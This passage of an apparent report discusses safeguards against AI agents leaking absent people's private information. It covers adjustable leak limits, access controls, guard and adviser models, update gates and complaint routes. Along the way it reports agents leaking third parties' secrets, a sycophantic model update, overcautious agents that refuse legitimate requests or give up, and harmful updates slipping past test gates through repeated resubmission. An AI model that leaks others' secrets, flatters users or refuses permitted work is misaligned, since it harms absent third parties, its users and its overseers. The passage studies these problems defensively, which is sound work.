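The step size *η* determines how fast *λ* changes. Suppose *c* = 2, *η* = 0.5 and *λ* starts at 1. If the agent leaks in 5% of test messages, *λ* rises to 1 + 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 2.5. If leaks then fall to 3%, they still exceed the 2% limit, so *λ* rises to 3. Once leaks reach 1.5%, *λ* falls to 2.75. If users later reward openness more strongly and leaks go back above the limit, *λ* rises until training brings leaks down, whereas a fixed weight would not adjust. *λ* can also overshoot, making the agent too secretive for a while.

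The method depends on measuring leaks accurately. If the operator estimated *L* from complaints, and only 2% of leaks led to one, an agent that leaked in half of its messages would appear to leak in 1% of them. The penalty for leaking would then fall to zero. The operator therefore has to estimate *L* from test scenarios in which someone has already marked what would be a leak. An agent could also meet an overall limit while often leaking one kind of information, such as news of a divorce, so separate limits for different kinds of information would help.

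A limit that the agent cannot meet causes a different problem, because *λ* keeps rising until usefulness hardly counts. The agent might then behave like one in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, whose privacy adviser was trained only to protect private items. That agent protected 97.4% of them but shared only 48.0% of the items it should have shared. A second limit, on omissions, would guard against this, though some models may be unable to meet both.

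#### Who sets the limit

The mathematics works for any value of *c*, so someone has to choose it. *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls* proposes that a robot learn from its user's feedback how heavily to weigh privacy. This is reasonable for the user's own secrets, but in Maria's office it would let her decide how much Daniel's secrets count. An operator has a similar conflict of interest, since a looser limit pleases its customers.

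A limit is easier for outsiders to understand than a weight, which means little to anyone who doesn't know how the operator measures usefulness. A regulator, a works council or a citizen panel could debate whether 2% is acceptable. If a company's agents send a million messages a day and 5% of them concern absent people, a 2% leak limit on those messages would allow up to 1,000 leaks a day.

### Controls outside the model

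Training makes leaks less likely but can't rule them out, and a later note or instruction may undo some of the training's effect. An operator can also control what the model reads and sends, and feedback that changes the model does not change these controls.

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, built a control on what the model reads and tested it on an invented clinic. An ordinary program sits between the assistant and the clinic's files, and passes on only what the person asking may see. Each file's label gives its sensitivity and the job roles that may receive it. The clinic also keeps a list of which patients each staff member is responsible for, so a doctor can't open the record of someone she doesn't treat. The program ignores the wording of the request, so even a persuasive argument can't widen access.

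The program decided all 2,520 combinations of 24 people and 105 documents exactly as the clinic's policy required. This result confirms that Thornton and colleagues built the program correctly, but it is not evidence that the policy is good.

Results were worse when language models wrote the labels. Across seven model setups, the program allowed 9 to 64 requests that the human-written policy refused. The models judged sensitivity correctly for 78% to 86% of documents, but listed exactly the right roles for 23% to 80%. Larger models were not consistently better. When each setup labeled the same documents five times, 13 to 124 access decisions changed between runs.

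The human labels came from a single annotator, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. But that can't explain why individual models gave conflicting answers. Thornton and colleagues conclude that accountable people should write the policy, since a document's contents don't determine who ought to receive it.

This control protects patients and employees from staff who shouldn't read their files. Like Daniel, most of these patients and employees are absent when someone makes a request. But the control limits only what reaches the assistant, and the assistant has the same permissions as the person using it. Maria is allowed to read the email about Daniel, so the program would pass it to the assistant, and nothing would then stop the assistant from telling the client.

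An operator could close this gap by applying the client's permissions whenever the assistant writes to the client. The assistant would then have to explain the delay without having seen the email. However, the labels cover whole documents, so if the email also gave the new delivery date, the assistant would not see that either.

#### Checking and guiding what the agent sends

*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* compares three ways of controlling what an agent sends. In each simulation, one person shares information with a second, and a third person's agent asks the second person's agent for it. The researchers decided beforehand which items the second person's agent could pass on. The first defense is a general privacy instruction. The second is a guard, a separate model that allows or blocks each outgoing message. The third is an adviser, which reads incoming material and tells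 the agent what it may share before the agent writes. The table shows how each defense performed on 100 new scenarios after the researchers had improved it using past failures.

| Defense | Private items protected (%) | Appropriate items shared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 80.7 |
| Instruction | 85.1 | 82.7 |
| Guard | 83.6 | 69.0 |
| Adviser | 94.2 | 80.6 |

The guard made the agent less helpful because it blocked messages without explaining how to fix them. The agent often retried until it gave up and shared nothing. The adviser gave specific guidance, such as telling the agent to decline a request for a credit score. When the researchers searched for new ways to extract information, the adviser protected 79.5% of private items, compared with 55.1% for the instruction and 50.3% for the guard.

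Before training, the guard wrongly treated sensitive information as something the agent could pass on because nothing had blocked it on its way in. Maria also learned of Daniel's illness properly, so a guard that made this mistake would let the client learn of it too.

These defenses protect someone other than the user of the agent that holds her information, so the results are more relevant to Daniel than results from tests of users' own secrets. She is less absent than Daniel, though, because she sent the information herself and knows who has it. Another difference is that the third person's agent asks for the information, while Maria's assistant may volunteer it.

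These controls prevent drift only while they stay fixed. If an operator trained the adviser on users' ratings, the adviser could drift just as the agent might. Users may also complain about blocked messages until whoever writes the policy relaxes it, though that person would at least have made a decision they might have to defend.

### Holding back updates

An operator can also test each change before it takes effect, by running the paired scenarios on the new version and releasing it only if leaks about other people and omissions both stay within set limits. A limited search in December 2026 found no published trial of this kind of testing for protecting third parties. The best argument for it is that OpenAI released a sycophantic update without testing it for sycophancy.

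Whoever runs the gate needs the authority to stop a release and should not depend on the release's success. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents about agents and found only four that clearly described an independent checker. They warn that a checker may share an agent's blind spots if both use the same model and information.

A harmful update can also pass a gate if a team keeps submitting new versions of it. Suppose the test catches a harmful update 80% of the time, and a team submits five slightly different, equally harmful versions. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The operator should therefore record every attempt and require stronger evidence after each failure.

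A full test is affordable for a new model but not for every note that a user's assistant saves. If each scenario costs two cents to run, a test with 400 pairs costs $16, far too much for one correction from Maria. A cheaper check could flag any new note that might affect what the assistant tells outsiders about other people. The assistant would follow a flagged note only in the current conversation until the operator had tested it. Many users will save nearly the same note, so the operator could test "give clients the real reason for delays" once and reuse the result.

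Removing a bad note later is harder than holding it back. The summaries, prompts and skills that an agent derives from a stored memory can survive its deletion, and Lin and colleagues warn that protecting one of these does not automatically protect the others. If Maria's assistant has used the note to write a template for client emails, deleting the note leaves the template in place. An operator therefore needs a record of what the agent derived from each note. In the research that Lin and colleagues reviewed, the direct evidence on protecting persistent data came from controlled experiments with agents' memories, so it is unclear how well such records would work in everyday use.

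Even gates that work will raise false alarms and hold back some harmless updates, including a few that fix security flaws. While an update is held back, the old version stays in use, with whatever leaks it already has.

### A way in for outsiders

All these safeguards depend on someone else's judgment of what Daniel would want. To correct that judgment, he would have to learn what the agent disclosed and have a way to object.

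In an audit published in August 2026, Shi and DiFranzo looked for such routes in 63 documents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical manuals and governance frameworks. Effects on third parties were clear in 30 of them, but only one clearly described a way to contest an action and have someone review it. It was a general proposal for contestable AI and did not describe a working agent. Forty documents clearly described how agents use tools, and 37 the records that agents keep.

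These counts don't show how many agents on the market accept complaints from outsiders. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their technical detail, and one person coded them without a second coder's check. Companies may have complaint procedures that their public documents leave out, and a paper about agents' abilities has little reason to describe one. The audit is better evidence that people who write about agents often acknowledge effects on others without explaining what those people can do about them.

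#### What a route would need

A usable way to object needs a disclosure that an agent acted, an identifier for the action, a contact and a remedy. Maria's assistant could end each email with a line saying that an AI agent wrote it, followed by a reference number and an address for objections. But Daniel would not see that line, because the email goes to the client.

Within a firm, the operator could send each employee a private monthly summary. Daniel's might read, "On March 3, an assistant told a client that you were ill", and give the reference number and the name of someone who handles objections. Shi and DiFranzo recommend much the same content: the action that involved the person, the authority claimed for it, the organization responsible and the available remedy. The summary would list every mention, so nobody would have to decide which ones were leaks, and Daniel wouldn't need to suspect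 anything before using his legal rights.

The firm can't undo the disclosure of Daniel's illness. It can apologize and ask the client to delete the email, but tracing the message back to the note that caused it would do more good. If a reviewer agrees with Daniel, the firm can suspend the note, which also protects the next colleague who falls ill. Only two of the audited documents clearly described how to repair the effects of an agent's action. Shi and DiFranzo advise stronger checks before actions that can't be undone, which usually include sending an email.

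A complaint route would not balance the feedback by itself. In the invented model, leaks still far outnumbered omissions when people reported 10% of leaks. If they reported only 2%, an operator would have to count each leak complaint fifteen times to bring openness down to 0.5, and would then count each false complaint fifteen times too.

#### False complaints and attempts to silence users

Some complaints will be false, and some will be attempts to silence a user. A man accused of abuse might object to every message that mentions him. A landlord might demand that a tenant's assistant stop telling the housing office about the damp in her flat.

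An operator can limit the damage by treating a complaint as a reason for review, not as an instruction. A reviewer can use the reference number to check whether the message exists and what it disclosed. Until the reviewer decides, the complaint should change, at most, how the agent treats information about the complainant, just as Maria's feedback loosens only the rules about her. No complaint should stop a user from seeking help from a court, the police, a doctor or a friend.

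Letting people search for their own names could be more dangerous than a false complaint. If the man could ask whether anyone's agent had mentioned him, a truthful answer might reveal that his former partner was preparing a case. Agents that serve private users should accept objections only to messages the complainant can identify, and never confirm whether others exist. This protects the user, but if a friend's personal assistant leaked Daniel's illness, he couldn't object because he wouldn't have the reference number. Monthly summaries at work are less risky, but a firm would still have to leave out some messages, such as a harassment complaint that names the employee.

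### The costs of prevention

Each of these safeguards will sometimes withhold information that somebody needs. The policy in Thornton and colleagues' clinic permitted 259 of the 2,520 requests. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the labels, the program refused 100 of those 259, or 39%, although this setup also led to the fewest improper disclosures. In a real clinic, some refusals would harm the patients whose privacy the program protects. Staff therefore need a way to override the program in an emergency, and the system needs to record who did so. Maria can get around a frustrating assistant more easily, by pasting the email into another one that has no safeguards.

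Prevention can also require more data about the people it protects. A rule such as "never mention Daniel's illness" records that he is ill. To follow Daniel's own wishes, an assistant also has to know that "Dan", "D. Hart" and "the colleague who's off sick" are the same person. Chen and colleagues warn that keeping information tied to specific people can mean storing more data about their identities for longer.

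An operator can avoid much of this by writing rules that apply to everyone, such as "tell clients nothing about anyone's health unless that person has agreed". To apply such a rule, the assistant usually needs to know only that the information isn't about the user. It needs a name only for exceptions that people have asked for. Logs need limits as well, because a full record of what agents did can become a record of what employees did. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that each person see only the part of the log they need, and that operators keep evidence long enough for a dispute but not indefinitely.

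Users are also worse off when an agent overrules them about their own lives. Maria's genetic counseling concerns her brother too, but she should not need his permission to tell a friend why she is worried. A strict assistant might also refuse to help her write to her sister about the weekends she spent covering for Daniel. Chen and colleagues report a similar problem with agents that negotiate for users, where methods that protected the user's private information could also make the agent refuse legitimate requests.

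The assistant could ask Maria for confirmation only when it is about to send sensitive information about someone else to a person who may not already know it. If it asked about every mention of another person, she would soon approve the requests without reading them. For the email to her sister, it would show Maria the sentence about Daniel's illness and send it if she agreed, but it would not treat her approval as permission to tell clients.
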